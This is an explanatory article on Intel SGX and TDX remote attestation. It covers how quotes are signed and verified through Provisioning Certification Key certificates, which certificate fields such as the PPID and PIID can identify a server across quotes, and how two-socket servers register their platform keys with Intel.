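# Intel SGX and TDX Provisioning Certification Keys: How Quotes Are Verified and Whether They Identify a Server

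## Why Intel servers carry attestation certificates

Intel's server processors can sign statements about the software they run, which Intel calls *quotes*. Producing and checking quotes is called *remote attestation*. Every quote depends on a chain of certificates that starts with Intel and includes one that belongs to a single machine, the certificate for its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Cloud companies and their customers use the chain to confirm that a remote server is a genuine Intel machine running the software they expect. Some also use the PCK, which is different for each machine, to work out whose server they are dealing with.

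Intel servers carry attestation certificates because customers process sensitive data on computers they rent. Suppose a hospital processes patient records on a cloud company's server. Encryption protects the records on disk and on the network, but the processor needs them in readable form to work on them. Whoever controls the server's operating system or its hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can ordinarily read them then too. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by IBM researchers based on public documents and source code, describes how newer processors keep data out of the host's reach even while working on it.

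The hospital also can't tell from a distance whether the protection is switched on, or whether the protected software is the software it chose. A dishonest operator could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was protected. Cheng and colleagues count this among the attacks the design has to stop, since anyone who can forge the evidence can set up a counterfeit environment and collect the secrets customers send to it. So the hospital wants proof before it sends the records.

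### Enclaves and trust domains

Intel sells two kinds of protected environment. The older, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protects part of a program. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, which Anati, Gueron and colleagues wrote at Intel while the company was still developing SGX, defines an *enclave* as a protected software container. The processor enforces access rules around the enclave's code, data and stack, and these rules apply even to the operating system. The paper treats attestation as part of the design because a service that sends secrets to an enclave over the internet has to verify that the enclave will protect them.

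TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) came later and protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a *trust domain*. Intel promotes it as easier to use with existing applications, since a customer can move a complete virtual machine into a trust domain. The processor encrypts the machine's data before sending them to main memory, using a key that only the processor can access, so the data are readable only inside the processor package. An Intel-signed program, the TDX Module, takes over the security-sensitive management of the virtual machine from the hypervisor.

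Cheng and colleagues explain that the threat model covers an attacker who controls the firmware, host operating system and hypervisor and has physical access to the hardware. It excludes fault injection and side channels, such as inferring a secret from a chip's power use. It also doesn't cover availability, because the operator can always decline to run the customer's machine.

### From a local report to a quote

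The evidence starts with *measurements*, which are cryptographic hashes of software as it loads. A hash function such as SHA-384 turns any amount of data into a 48-byte value, and altering one bit of the data gives an entirely different value. Each trust domain has five registers for measurements. One of them, MRTD (Measurement of Trust Domain), covers the first memory pages that the hypervisor loads, which contain the virtual firmware. Its value is final before the machine starts. The other four, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], start at zero and record what loads later: the firmware's configuration goes into the first, the operating system kernel and its boot parameters into the second, and applications into the third, while the fourth is in reserve. Each new entry changes a register by the rule

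RTMR[i] ← SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ value)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to a register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a program that loads late has no way to erase the trace of one that loaded before it.

The trust domain then asks the TDX Module for a *report*. The report contains the measurements, version information about the TDX Module, the processor's security version, and 64 bytes chosen by the trust domain. The processor adds a message authentication code, a check value that can be computed only with a secret key. Only the processor can use that key, so the report can be verified only on the machine that made it. The hospital has no copy of the key, and if Intel handed out copies, anyone who had one could forge reports.

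So that a stranger can check the report, the server passes it to the *quoting enclave*, an Intel-signed SGX enclave on the same host. The quoting enclave uses a processor instruction to check the report's authentication code, which shows that the report came from this machine. It then signs the report with a private key, the *attestation key*, and the signed report is the quote. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce new ones.

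TDX still needs SGX because of this step. The attestation key has to be kept on a machine whose operating system and hypervisor the customer doesn't trust, and an operator who could read the key could sign a quote for any software. SGX already provided a protected place for such a key, and Intel reused most of SGX's attestation machinery for TDX. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, therefore requires SGX on every platform that produces TDX quotes.

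The 64 free bytes tie the quote to the current conversation. The hospital can send a random number and check that it appears in the quote, which shows that the quote isn't a replay of an old one. Or the trust domain can include the hash of the public key it uses for its encrypted connection. The hospital then knows it is connected to the environment the quote describes, and an attacker can't forward the hospital's request to an honest server and return that server's answer. Cheng and colleagues describe another use, in which the customer sends an encrypted disk image to the cloud and releases the decryption key only after the quote passes its checks.

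### The chain from Intel to the quote

A valid signature shows that whoever holds a certain private key signed the quote. It doesn't show that the holder is a real quoting enclave on real Intel hardware. That evidence comes from certificates, which are signed statements by some authority that a public key belongs to a particular holder. If the authority later withdraws a statement, it adds the certificate to a certificate revocation list, a signed list that anyone relying on its certificates should check.

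A second Intel-signed enclave on the server, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), holds the PCK. When the quoting enclave first sets itself up, it generates an attestation key pair and sends the public key to the PCE. The PCE confirms that the request comes from a legitimate quoting enclave on the same machine, then signs the public key with the PCK. Cheng and colleagues compare the PCE to a local certification authority. One advantage of having two enclaves is that other companies can write and sign their own quoting enclaves, which Intel allows in its orientation guide.

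The certificate authorities above the PCK belong to Intel. Intel's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, whose key signs the PCK certificate, according to *Intel SGX Remote Attestation*, part of the documentation for Sharemind, a platform for computing on confidential data.

| Key | Holder | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Intel | The intermediate authority's certificate |
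| Intermediate key | Intel | The PCK certificate of one machine |
| PCK | The PCE on the server | The attestation public key |
| Attestation key | The quoting enclave on the server | The quote |

Someone checking a quote follows these signatures from the quote up to Intel's root, along with other checks on revocation and software versions.

Intel can certify the PCK inside a customer's machine because it knows the key's origin. According to Sharemind, the PCK derives from each processor's own root provisioning key, which Intel keeps on record for attestation. Servers with several processors instead derive the PCK from platform keys that they establish at assembly and that the owner must register with Intel.

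A customer who stops trusting the cloud company therefore has to trust Intel a great deal. According to Cheng and colleagues, the customer relies on Intel to make the processor, to sign the TDX Module and the enclaves, and to run the Provisioning Certification Service, which issues the PCK certificates. Intel publishes source code for much of the software, but a customer who reads it still has to take Intel's word that the signed version matches.

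### From anonymous groups to one key per machine

Intel's first SGX attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), used group signatures instead of a certificate for each machine. Many processors belong to one group, each with its own private key, and a single public key verifies all their signatures. According to Intel, a successful check establishes that a member of a valid group signed the quote, without revealing which member.

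Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) explains that the company built its attestation service around a "Direct Anonymous Attestation" scheme to protect users' privacy. This made sense for the hardware of the time. SGX was a feature of consumer processors, and according to an Intel support article, every consumer processor that supported SGX also supported EPID. Laptop owners have an interest in not letting every online service recognise their machine by its signature, an interest that owners of large numbers of servers usually don't share.

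EPID also required a company to send every quote it received to Intel's online attestation service to be checked. By late 2018 Intel had published an alternative, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), a set of software and data that let other companies run their own attestation services. In the abstract of its white paper on the design, Intel describes the change as a move to "classical public key algorithms such as ECDSA or RSA". DCAP uses ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. It's an ordinary signature scheme in which one public key matches one private key, so the signer isn't hidden within a group.

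Intel's orientation guide gives four reasons for the new arrangement:

- Some organisations run large parts of their networks where no internet service is reachable.
- Some don't want to outsource decisions about trust.
- Peer-to-peer and other widely distributed applications work better without a single point of verification.
- Some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy properties.

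DCAP lets an operator produce and check quotes without contacting Intel each time. The operator downloads the certificates and other Intel-signed data when it deploys its servers and stores them in a local cache. The data needed for checking go out of date, and Intel's current guide tells operators to refresh them at least every 30 days.

Most of these reasons concern who checks a quote and where. Only the conflict with EPID's privacy concerns telling machines apart. Intel's current page on the subject, *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, puts that reason more bluntly, describing DCAP as useful to providers who need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted". Neither document names a place where anonymity isn't permitted. Intel seems to have mainly wanted to stop being involved in its customers' daily operations, with identifiable machines as a consequence that some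 customers welcomed.

The certificate service needs a machine's Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a number unique to that machine, to find the right certificate. Intel recognised that this could cause trouble, noting in the 2018 update that one job of the SGX launch enclave, which decides what other enclaves may run, is to prevent abuse of the PPID where privacy matters. DCAP required Flexible Launch Control, a processor feature that moved this decision from Intel to the platform's owner, who could then also decide which enclaves could obtain the PPID.

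Intel then left EPID out of its third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and ruled it out for all later ones. The support article attributes this mainly to data-centre customers, who had moved to ECDSA because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Intel shut down the EPID service on April 2, 2025, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. SGX now supports only ECDSA attestation through DCAP. Companies that don't want to run their own checks can pay for Intel's hosted service, Trust Authority.

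### Which processors support SGX and TDX

SGX reached Intel's servers before TDX. Intel launched DCAP on the Xeon E, a processor for small servers. The move to multi-socket servers came with the third generation of Xeon Scalable, according to Ragulan_Intel, an Intel employee writing on the company's support forum. TDX arrived with the fourth generation on selected machines at four cloud providers, and became generally available with the fifth, according to slides for a developers' conference (Intel, 2024).

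| Server processor | SGX | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon E | Yes | No |
| Xeon D-1700, D-1800, D-2700 and D-2800 | Yes | No |
| 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable (Ice Lake) | Yes | No |
| 4th Gen Xeon Scalable (Sapphire Rapids) | Yes | Yes |
| 5th Gen Xeon Scalable (Emerald Rapids) | Yes | Yes |
| Xeon 6 (Granite Rapids and Sierra Forest) | Yes | Yes |
| Xeon 6+ | Yes | Yes |

The SGX column follows Intel's processor list, and the TDX column follows *Hardware Selection*, the part of Intel's TDX guide on choosing a server. Intel advertises both features for the Xeon 6+, which went on sale in the second quarter of 2026. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, which tracks security updates for supported processors, includes Ice Lake and every later generation up to Xeon 6. The successor, Xeon 7 (Diamond Rapids), is due in 2027, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips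 2026* (2026). To produce TDX quotes on one of these processors, the operator also has to enable both SGX and TDX in the server's firmware settings.

TDX may not depend on SGX for much longer. *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026), a set of proposed changes to the Linux kernel, describes how the TDX Module could produce quotes itself, without a quoting enclave. The method follows the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard framework for building attestation evidence in layers. The quote would contain all the evidence, and the operator would no longer need to fetch a certificate from Intel first. The two methods will probably both be in use for a while. In the discussion of those changes, Fang (2026, *x86/virt/tdx*) calls DICE "just one of the ways" to generate a quote and points out that TDX can fall back on the existing SGX method. Quotes produced that way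 still depend on a PCK certificate.

A valid certificate chain shows the hospital that the server is a genuine Intel machine. The hospital may not care which of the cloud company's thousands of machines it got, and under EPID it could not have found out. But the chain now includes a certificate for a key that belongs to one machine, so the evidence that a server is genuine might also reveal which server it is. How much it reveals depends first on what Intel writes in that certificate.

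## Reading one server's PCK certificate

Intel's public specification for PCK certificates (Intel, 2020) lists every field, with its size and the rules for when it appears. Intel's online documentation for its certificate service also includes a complete sample certificate for a server with more than one processor. The sample comes from a test system and several of its values look like filler, but all of its extensions are in the specification. A certificate from a two-socket server in the hospital's cloud would have the same layout.

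PCK certificates use X.509, the same format as website certificates. The standard part of an X.509 certificate contains the issuer's name, the holder's name, the dates its validity starts and ends, and a public key. The issuer can also add its own extensions, and Intel puts nearly all of the certificate's information about the server in them.

### The certificates above it

| Certificate | Issuer | Validity | Purpose |
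|---|---|---|---|
| Root CA | Itself | Until December 31, 2049 | Issues the next three certificates |
| PCK Platform CA | Root CA | About 15 years | Issues PCK certificates for servers with several processors |
| PCK Processor CA | Root CA | About 15 years | Issues PCK certificates for machines with one processor |
| TCB Signing | Root CA | About 7 years | Signs Intel's data on patch levels |
| PCK certificate | Platform CA or Processor CA | About 7 years | Certifies one machine's key at one patch level |

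Intel runs two intermediate certificate authorities (CAs), and a two-socket server gets its certificate from the one called the Platform CA. The issuer's name therefore shows which of the two kinds of machine the certificate belongs to. The root and both intermediate CAs each publish a revocation list. All five kinds of certificate use 256-bit ECDSA keys on the same standard curve.

Intel also limits what each key may do. The root certificate allows one layer of authorities below it, and the Platform CA and Processor CA can't create further authorities. Intel marks the PCK certificate to show that its key can't issue certificates. So when the PCE signs an attestation key, it produces a proof in Intel's own format rather than another X.509 certificate. An ordinary certificate library can check the chain from the root to the PCK certificate, but a verifier needs software written for Intel quotes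 to check the rest.

The sample certificate is valid for seven years, from July 27, 2020 to July 27, 2027. The firmware a certificate describes can have known flaws long before the certificate expires, so the verifier has to look at the extensions, rather than the expiry date, to judge whether a server is up to date.

### Intel's extensions

These are the extensions in the sample. The long values are in hexadecimal, where two digits make one byte.

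| Field | Size | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| PPID | 16 bytes | AE0711A93D4EBCEA177DF9F0C2D2BA08 |
| TCB component versions | 16 numbers, each 0 to 255 | 0, 240, 123, 90, 117, 237, 136, 6, 196, 106, 28, 115, 82, 157, 150, 155 |
| PCESVN | A number up to 65,535 | 19693 |
| CPUSVN | 16 bytes | 00F07B5A75ED8806C46A1C73529D969B |
| PCE-ID | 2 bytes | 0000 |
| FMSPC | 6 bytes | 8FFC0A020000 |
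| SGX type | A small number | 1 |
| PIID | 16 bytes | 38729A2465075A4E00E00BB95AF87CEB |
| Dynamic Platform | Yes or no | Yes |
| Cached Keys | Yes or no | Yes |
| SMT Enabled | Yes or no | Yes |

The PIID and the three yes-or-no flags appear only in certificates from the Platform CA. The other fields are mandatory in every PCK certificate.

The second, third and fourth rows describe how well patched the machine is. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware, microcode and firmware that the machine's security depends on. Intel divides it into up to 16 components and gives each a security version number, which shows when security updates have reached that component. This number may differ from the firmware's ordinary version number, since a release can add functions without fixing a security flaw. PCESVN is the security version of the PCE. CPUSVN combines the component versions in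 one string. In the sample, its 16 bytes are the 16 component numbers in order, written in hexadecimal (240 is F0 and 123 is 7B).

The certificate contains the component numbers but not their meanings. To interpret them, a verifier needs TCB Info, a separate table that Intel signs and publishes for each type of machine. In a sample table for one server type, Intel labels the first component as microcode that the firmware loads early and the second as microcode that the operating system or hypervisor loads later. The eighth is the loader for the TDX Module. Nine of the 16 components in that table have version 0, so this server type seems to use fewer than half of them.

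The certificate has no field for the TDX Module's version. A verifier reads that version from the quote, along with a second set of 16 version numbers that apply only to TDX. A PCK certificate therefore describes the SGX side of the machine even when the customer is using TDX.

According to Intel's glossary, the PCE-ID identifies the version of the PCE that generated the PPID and the PCK. It isn't specific to a machine, and it is 0000 in the sample certificate and in both of Intel's sample tables.

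The three flags record settings:

- *Dynamic Platform* shows whether the owner can add processors to the server after registering it.
- *Cached Keys* shows whether Intel has kept a copy of the server's root keys, which depends on how the owner registered it.
- *SMT Enabled* shows whether the server uses simultaneous multithreading, in which one processor core runs more than one thread at a time. A cautious customer may want this off, because threads that share a core can leak information to each other.

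### The code for a type of machine

FMSPC stands for family, model, stepping, platform type and custom SKU. A stepping is a minor revision of a chip design, and a custom SKU is a product variant. The FMSPC in the sample certificate appears to be a test value, but Intel's sample TCB Info tables for SGX and TDX both use 50806F000000, which can be decoded.

It can be decoded using another code, the CPUID, which Intel processors report to software. An Intel support article explains that the CPUID combines the processor's family, model and stepping in hexadecimal. Intel's security guidance lists the CPUIDs 806F5, 806F6, 806F7 and 806F8 for Sapphire Rapids, its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. WikiChip, a reference site on processors, lists Sapphire Rapids as family 6, extended model 8 and model F. In 806F8, the first 8 is therefore the extended model, the 6 is the family, the F is the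 model and the last 8 is the stepping. The two model digits together, 8F, are 143 in decimal (8 × 16 + 15).

The same digits, 806F, follow the first two digits of 50806F000000, so the code belongs to a Sapphire Rapids machine. Likewise, the FMSPC of an Ice Lake server should contain 606A and that of an Emerald Rapids server C06F. The meaning of the leading 50 and the trailing zeros is less certain, because Intel's specification lists the components of the FMSPC but not which digits encode them. These digits presumably cover the platform type and custom variant. The digit after 806F is 0, which doesn't match any of the four steppings in Intel's list, so this code apparently covers all of them.

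Every server of the type has the same FMSPC because Intel publishes one table of patch data, called TCB Info, for each FMSPC. A verifier reads the FMSPC from the certificate and requests the matching table from Intel's service. The request contains nothing else about the machine, so the verifier gets the same table for the hospital's server as for a bank's server with the code 50806F000000. Intel also publishes the full list of FMSPCs that support DCAP, sorted into client machines, single-socket servers and multi-socket servers.

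One FMSPC can cover a very broad group of processors. Intel's guidance lists Platinum, Gold, Silver and Bronze server processors, along with some workstation processors, under the same four CPUIDs. Unless the remaining digits of the FMSPC separate them, a reader can't use it to tell an expensive server from a cheap one.

The SGX type also describes a class of machines. The 2020 specification has two values, 0 for standard and 1 for scalable. Fortanix's *pckcrt.rs*, an open-source certificate reader based on the later revision 1.5, recognises a third, 2, for "scalable with integrity". According to comments in the code, type 1 machines keep enclave memory confidential, while type 2 machines also protect its integrity by guarding against changes. Fortanix gives one of Microsoft Azure's virtual machine series as an example of type 1 and its own appliance as an example of type 2. A customer worried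 about tampering with memory chips could use this field to reject some servers.

### Finding an identifier that lasts

The holder's name on a PCK certificate is always "Intel SGX PCK Certificate" at Intel Corporation, Santa Clara, California. Unlike the name on a website's certificate, it shows only what kind of certificate it is, so it doesn't distinguish one server from another.

The serial number identifies a certificate, and one server can have several certificates. In the sample, the serial number is 20 bytes long and starts with 8C7AFC43, and no other certificate from the same issuer should have it. Intel's service can return a certificate for every TCB level that TCB Info lists for the processor family. The sample table for 50806F000000 has two levels, which differ only in the PCE's version (11 for the current level and 5 for the old one). A server of that type would have two certificates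 with different serial numbers, and would switch to the other certificate after a PCE update. Servers with several processors can also request certificates for a particular configuration, so changing the settings may also change the serial number.

The public key has the same weakness. Intel defines the PCK as unique to a processor or platform and its TCB, so a security update that moves the machine to a new TCB level gives it a new PCK. A list of known public keys would therefore go out of date unless it included the keys for every level.

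The PPID doesn't depend on the TCB, so it stays the same when the owner installs new microcode or a new PCE. All of a machine's certificates contain it. It identifies the processor on a single-processor server, and on a two-socket server it identifies the *platform instance*, the combination of processors that share one set of keys. The PIID identifies the same instance and is also independent of the TCB. Both identifiers last as long as the instance, which the owner can replace by resetting the keys.

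| Field | Different on every server? | Unchanged by a security update? |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's name | No | Yes |
| FMSPC | No | Yes |
| SGX type | No | Yes |
| TCB component versions, CPUSVN and PCESVN | No | No |
| Serial number | Yes | No |
| PCK public key | Yes | No |
| PPID | Yes | Yes |
| PIID | Yes | Yes |

Only the PPID and the PIID have the right answer in both columns. The PPID covers more servers, because certificates from the Processor CA have no PIID. A record of servers based on PIIDs would leave out the Xeon E machines that Intel classes as single-socket.

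### Two descriptions of the PIID

A newer Intel document, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), proposes a format for signed statements about who owns a server. Each statement identifies the server by its PIID. The proposal differs from the 2020 specification in allowing the PIID to be 16 or 32 bytes long and in using a different object identifier for it. An object identifier is a dotted number that software uses to recognize what a piece of data is, and every extension in an X.509 certificate has one.

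| Document | Object identifier | Length of the PIID |
|---|---|---|
| PCK certificate specification, revision 1.4 | 1.2.840.113741.1.13.1.6 | 16 bytes |
| Proposed ownership statement | 2.16.840.1.113741.1.13.2.6.1 | 16 or 32 bytes |

Bronk and colleagues write that their number matches the one in the platform certificate, and they cite revision 1.5 of the specification. But the sample certificate in Intel's current documentation still has the older number, with a PIID of 16 bytes, so a program that searched it for the newer number would find nothing.

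The conflict is smaller than it looks because the two object identifiers are used for different things. The one in the certificate marks the field that contains the PIID. The one in the ownership statement labels the kind of environment the statement applies to, and the PIID is in another field. Bronk and colleagues require the verifier to compare the PIID from the server's evidence with the PIID in the statement byte for byte, over the full length. A 16-byte PIID from a certificate can therefore match a 16-byte PIID in an ownership statement even though the object identifiers differ. By "matches", Bronk and colleagues probably mean that the two identifiers correspond, since both come from Intel's own ranges and have a 6 in the place for the PIID.

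They don't explain when a PIID would have 32 bytes. The longer form may be for later kinds of evidence, such as quotes made without a PCK certificate. For certificates like the sample, software should look for the number ending in 13.1.6 and expect 16 bytes. It is still wise to leave room for 32 bytes when storing PIIDs in a database, because the proposal treats PIIDs of different lengths as different and doesn't allow a verifier to shorten one to fit.

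### Linking two quotes

When a server requests its certificate from Intel, it can send the PPID only as a 384-byte block encrypted with a 3,072-bit RSA key. The certificate Intel returns contains the same PPID unencrypted. If the server includes that certificate in its quotes, anyone who receives a quote can read the PPID.

*dcap-qvl 0.4.0*, an open-source program for checking quotes, reads the PCK certificate in a few simple steps. It finds the certificate chain inside a quote and takes the first certificate, which is the PCK certificate. It then looks up Intel's extensions by their object identifiers and returns the PPID, the FMSPC and, if there is one, the PIID. These steps require no secret key or request to Intel. The program also accepts quotes that contain the PCK certificate without the rest of the chain, but it returns an error if a quote has another kind of data in that place.

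To find out whether two quotes come from the same machine, the hospital would first verify both certificate chains up to Intel's root, because a forged certificate could contain any PPID. It would then compare the two 16-byte PPIDs. If they match, both quotes come from the same processor or platform instance. If they differ, the quotes probably come from different machines, but the PPIDs would also differ if the owner of a two-socket server had reset it between the two quotes.

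The hospital could use this to notice that the virtual machine it rented in June runs on the same server as the one it rented in January. Two customers who compare their quotes could discover that they share a server, even if the cloud company would rather not tell them. Someone with quotes from many of the company's virtual machines could estimate how many servers it uses by counting the different PPIDs. None of this requires permission from the company or Intel.

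The PIID allows the same comparison on servers that have one. Bronk and colleagues warn that it "can be used to track a platform across attestation flows", but note that resetting the server ends this tracking. A cloud company couldn't hide the PPID just by leaving the certificate out of its quotes, because customers who check the signatures themselves still need the PCK's public key, and the certificate they get elsewhere also includes the PPID. To keep the PPID from its customers, the company would have to persuade them to let someone else check the signatures.

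### What the certificate leaves out

The PPID is a number without a meaning of its own. It lets the hospital recognise a server that it has met before, but the certificate has no field for several things that a customer or an investigator would want to know next:

- **The owner.** The only organisation in the certificate is Intel. Bronk and colleagues give this gap as the reason for their proposal, since customers often want to know whether the cloud company they are paying really operates the server.
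- **The address.** The only place in the certificate is Santa Clara, which is the same for a server in Frankfurt or Singapore.
- **The chassis serial number.** Someone standing in front of the server can read the number on its case but can't match it to a PPID using the certificate.
- **The accelerators.** A server with eight graphics processors for AI and a server with none could have the same FMSPC and the same patch level. Their certificates wouldn't show the difference.

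The certificate names the Platform CA as its issuer, which shows that Intel treats the machine as a multi-processor platform, but no field gives the number of processors.

A request to Intel's service for a PCK certificate has no field for the server's owner or address. It contains the encrypted PPID or a record that the processors produced, together with the PCE-ID and, if it is for a single certificate, the version numbers. The subscription key that would connect the request to an Intel account is optional. To learn whose server signed a quote, the hospital needs a separate record that pairs the PPID or PIID with an owner, and it has to trust whoever made that record.

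## Registering a two-socket server with Intel

Intel issues every PCK certificate, so someone trying to find a server's owner might check Intel's records. How a server gets its certificate determines what Intel can record, and the process takes more steps for a two-socket server like those in the hospital's cloud.

### Keys from the factory

Intel builds secret keys into each processor using fuses, parts of the chip that it can set only once. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes two of these keys. Enclaves encrypt stored data with keys derived from the *sealing root key*. The PCK is derived from the *provisioning root key*, of which Intel keeps a copy.

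Intel can certify a single-socket machine using only its copy of the processor's provisioning root key. The processor derives its PCK from the root key, and Intel derives the same key pair from its copy, so Intel can put the public key in a certificate without contacting the machine. When the owner sets up the server, its software gets the certificate from Intel's service. The owner doesn't have to register the machine first.

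Few servers qualify for this, because Intel counts only the Xeon E family as single-socket. It treats Xeon D and Xeon Scalable servers as multi-socket, however many processors are installed. In its TDX guide, Intel warns that a Xeon Scalable server with only one processor still needs registration. The Xeon E doesn't support TDX, so a company that wants TDX quotes has to register its servers.

A two-socket server needs new keys that belong to the whole platform, because its processors have different factory keys. The operating system moves programs between processors, and an enclave that requests a key must get the same one on both. The processors can't share one of their factory keys, because Johnson and colleagues rule out letting a factory key leave its chip.

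For registration, each processor made for these servers has a Processor Registration ID (PRID), a 128-bit number unique to that processor, and a *platform registration key*, a 3,072-bit RSA key pair that the processor derives from its own hardware key. (Intel also expands PRID as Provisioning Registration ID.) Intel issues a certificate for each registration key, and another whenever it releases microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, with a higher security version. When the processors leave the factory, Intel can recognise each one but cannot tell which two will end up in the same server.

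### The first boot

Suppose a manufacturer puts processors A and B in a server, and the cloud company switches it on with SGX enabled. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, looks in its flash memory for stored platform keys and finds none. It then starts a procedure that Intel (2021) calls Initial Platform Establishment:

1. **The processors agree on a secret.** They communicate through ordinary memory, which an attacker may be able to read, so they use a method based on Diffie–Hellman key agreement. In its basic form, A picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, B picks b and sends gᵇ, and both compute gᵃᵇ. Someone who sees only the messages can't feasibly work out the result. Each processor signs the exchange with its registration key.
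2. **They compare settings.** If the memory configurations or other important settings conflict, SGX stays off.
3. **They generate the platform keys.** These are random 128-bit keys, one for the current microcode security version and one for each lower version. If the owner later goes back to older microcode, the server can still use the keys for that version but not the newer ones.
4. **They store the keys.** Each processor encrypts its own copy with its hardware key, and the BIOS writes the result, a *key blob*, to flash. If A fails, B can still decrypt its copy.
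5. **They produce the platform manifest.** This is the record that the owner will send to Intel.

The platform manifest describes every processor in the server and includes a signature from each one. It also contains the platform keys, encrypted so that only the Registration Service can read them. Judging by the sizes that Intel's service accepts, a manifest is between about 8 and 56 kilobytes.

The glossary in Intel's guide incorrectly describes the platform keys as encrypted with the service's authentication key, which the service uses for signing. A reply to Anandakumar on Intel's support forum confirms that they are encrypted with the service's separate encryption key. The current web edition of the guide still has the mistake.

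The first boot also creates the platform instance that the PIID identifies. On later boots, the processors decrypt their key blobs, set up their secure channel again and continue with the same platform keys. The server doesn't need to contact Intel for this. SGX works on a server that its owner never registers, but an unregistered server can't produce evidence that a remote customer could check.

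The BIOS passes the manifest to the host operating system through a UEFI variable, a small piece of data that firmware and software can share. By default, virtual machines can't read this variable. Intel's *SGX Registration Server Request* classifies the manifest as privacy-sensitive and recommends exposing it to software only until registration is complete. After Intel's retrieval tool reads the manifest, it signals the BIOS not to provide it again. Intel advises operators to store the file safely, because if they lose it, they have to reset the server's keys to get a new manifest.

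### What the Registration Service checks

The Registration Service has a database of all the registration-key certificates that Intel has issued. When a manifest arrives, the service looks up every processor in it, verifies the signatures and checks that Intel hasn't revoked the certificates. It also checks that the processors are compatible and that their arrangement is valid. Intel lists these reasons for rejecting a manifest, apart from badly formed requests:

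| Error | Reason |
|---|---|
| PackageNotFound | Intel's service doesn't recognise at least one processor |
| InvalidOrRevokedPackage | A processor is invalid or revoked |
| IncompatiblePackage | At least one processor is incompatible with the others |
| InvalidPlatformManifest | The platform's configuration is invalid |
| InvalidRegistrationServer | The manifest is meant for a different registration service |
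| CachedKeysPolicyViolation | The owner already chose a different policy on whether Intel stores the keys |

Intel rejects the server if either processor is bad. If B were a counterfeit, it would need a registration key that Intel had certified, and a key its maker invented wouldn't be in the database. The server would still start with SGX enabled, but Intel wouldn't issue it a PCK certificate.

If the manifest passes, the service decrypts the platform keys. It computes the PCK's public key from them and from what Intel knows about the PCE, the enclave that will use the PCK. Intel can then issue certificates as it does for a single-socket machine. An owner who registers directly also gets the server's unencrypted PPID, as 32 hexadecimal digits.

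Registration therefore gives Intel the secrets from which the server derives its PCK. Someone with those secrets could presumably compute the private key and sign for a server that doesn't exist. Johnson and colleagues address part of this problem by allowing a server only one registration service at a time, because a verifier would otherwise have to trust two. To switch services, the owner has to turn SGX off, and the server then discards its keys and creates a new instance. But the platform keys don't give Intel the hospital's stored data. The keys that encrypt enclave data also depend on another value unique to the instance, and Intel notes that the platform key alone isn't enough to decrypt that data.

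### Direct and indirect registration

The owner can choose whether Intel keeps the platform keys. In *direct registration*, the owner sends the manifest to the Registration Service, which stores the keys. In *indirect registration*, the owner sends it to the Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) as part of a request for certificates. The PCS forwards the manifest to the Registration Service, which discards the keys after using them.

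| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| First recipient of the manifest | Registration Service | PCS |
| Platform keys at Intel | Stored | Discarded after use |
| CachedKeys flag in the certificate | True | False |
| Needed for later certificate requests | PPID or manifest | Manifest |

Direct registration is more convenient than indirect registration. An owner can install Intel's registration agent, which runs when the operating system starts and sends any waiting manifest to Intel. The agent needs an internet connection, and the BIOS setting that lets it run automatically is off by default. Intel recommends the agent mainly for workstations and testing. An owner who registers indirectly has to keep the manifest, because Intel won't have the keys the next time the server needs a certificate.

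The cloud company can't switch a server between direct and indirect registration while the platform instance exists. If it registers the server indirectly and later tries to register it directly, Intel's service rejects the manifest. To switch, the company has to reset the server's keys.

An owner who chooses indirect registration prevents Intel from storing the server's secrets but probably doesn't hide the server's existence. Intel keeps what it calls "standard platform metadata", a term its API documentation doesn't define. The metadata must include something that identifies the instance, or the service couldn't reject a later attempt at direct registration. Intel also has to know the PPID at least briefly, since it writes the PPID into the certificate. It's unclear whether Intel keeps the PPID afterward. The service doesn't accept later certificate requests by PPID, and Intel explains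 that it lacks the platform keys needed to generate a certificate.

### Fetching certificates in bulk

After direct registration, a server can use its encrypted PPID to request its certificate. The encryption includes random data, so encrypting the same PPID gives a different result each time. Someone who intercepts two requests can't tell from the encrypted values whether they came from the same server.

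This randomness makes it harder for the cloud company's software to find the right certificate for each server, so Intel's tools use a separate platform identifier. By default, this is the QE_ID, a number that the quoting enclave generates, but the operator can supply another value. According to Intel's guide, the QE_ID isn't a hardware identifier. The identifier in the cloud company's certificate database may therefore be unrelated to the PPID that customers see.

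The optional subscription key affects how many requests Intel accepts. Each account gets two keys, so the holder can replace one without interrupting service. Intel limits requests separately for each key, while everyone without a key shares a single limit. A cloud company with thousands of servers therefore has a practical reason to identify itself, even where Intel doesn't require it to.

Intel's terms of use require a local cache for production workloads. Intel publishes the source code of the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS), and installing it requires a subscription key. An operator can run a PCCS on every server or one for the whole data centre.

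Suppose the cloud company installs 1,000 servers in a building without internet access. In the offline procedure that Intel describes, its staff would:

1. run a retrieval tool on each server, which writes the manifest and other platform data to a file;
2. copy the 1,000 files to a computer with internet access, which doesn't need to support TDX;
3. merge them into one list and send the data to the PCS;
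4. receive the PCK certificates, along with the data that verifiers need, in one file;
5. carry that file back and load it into the caching service.

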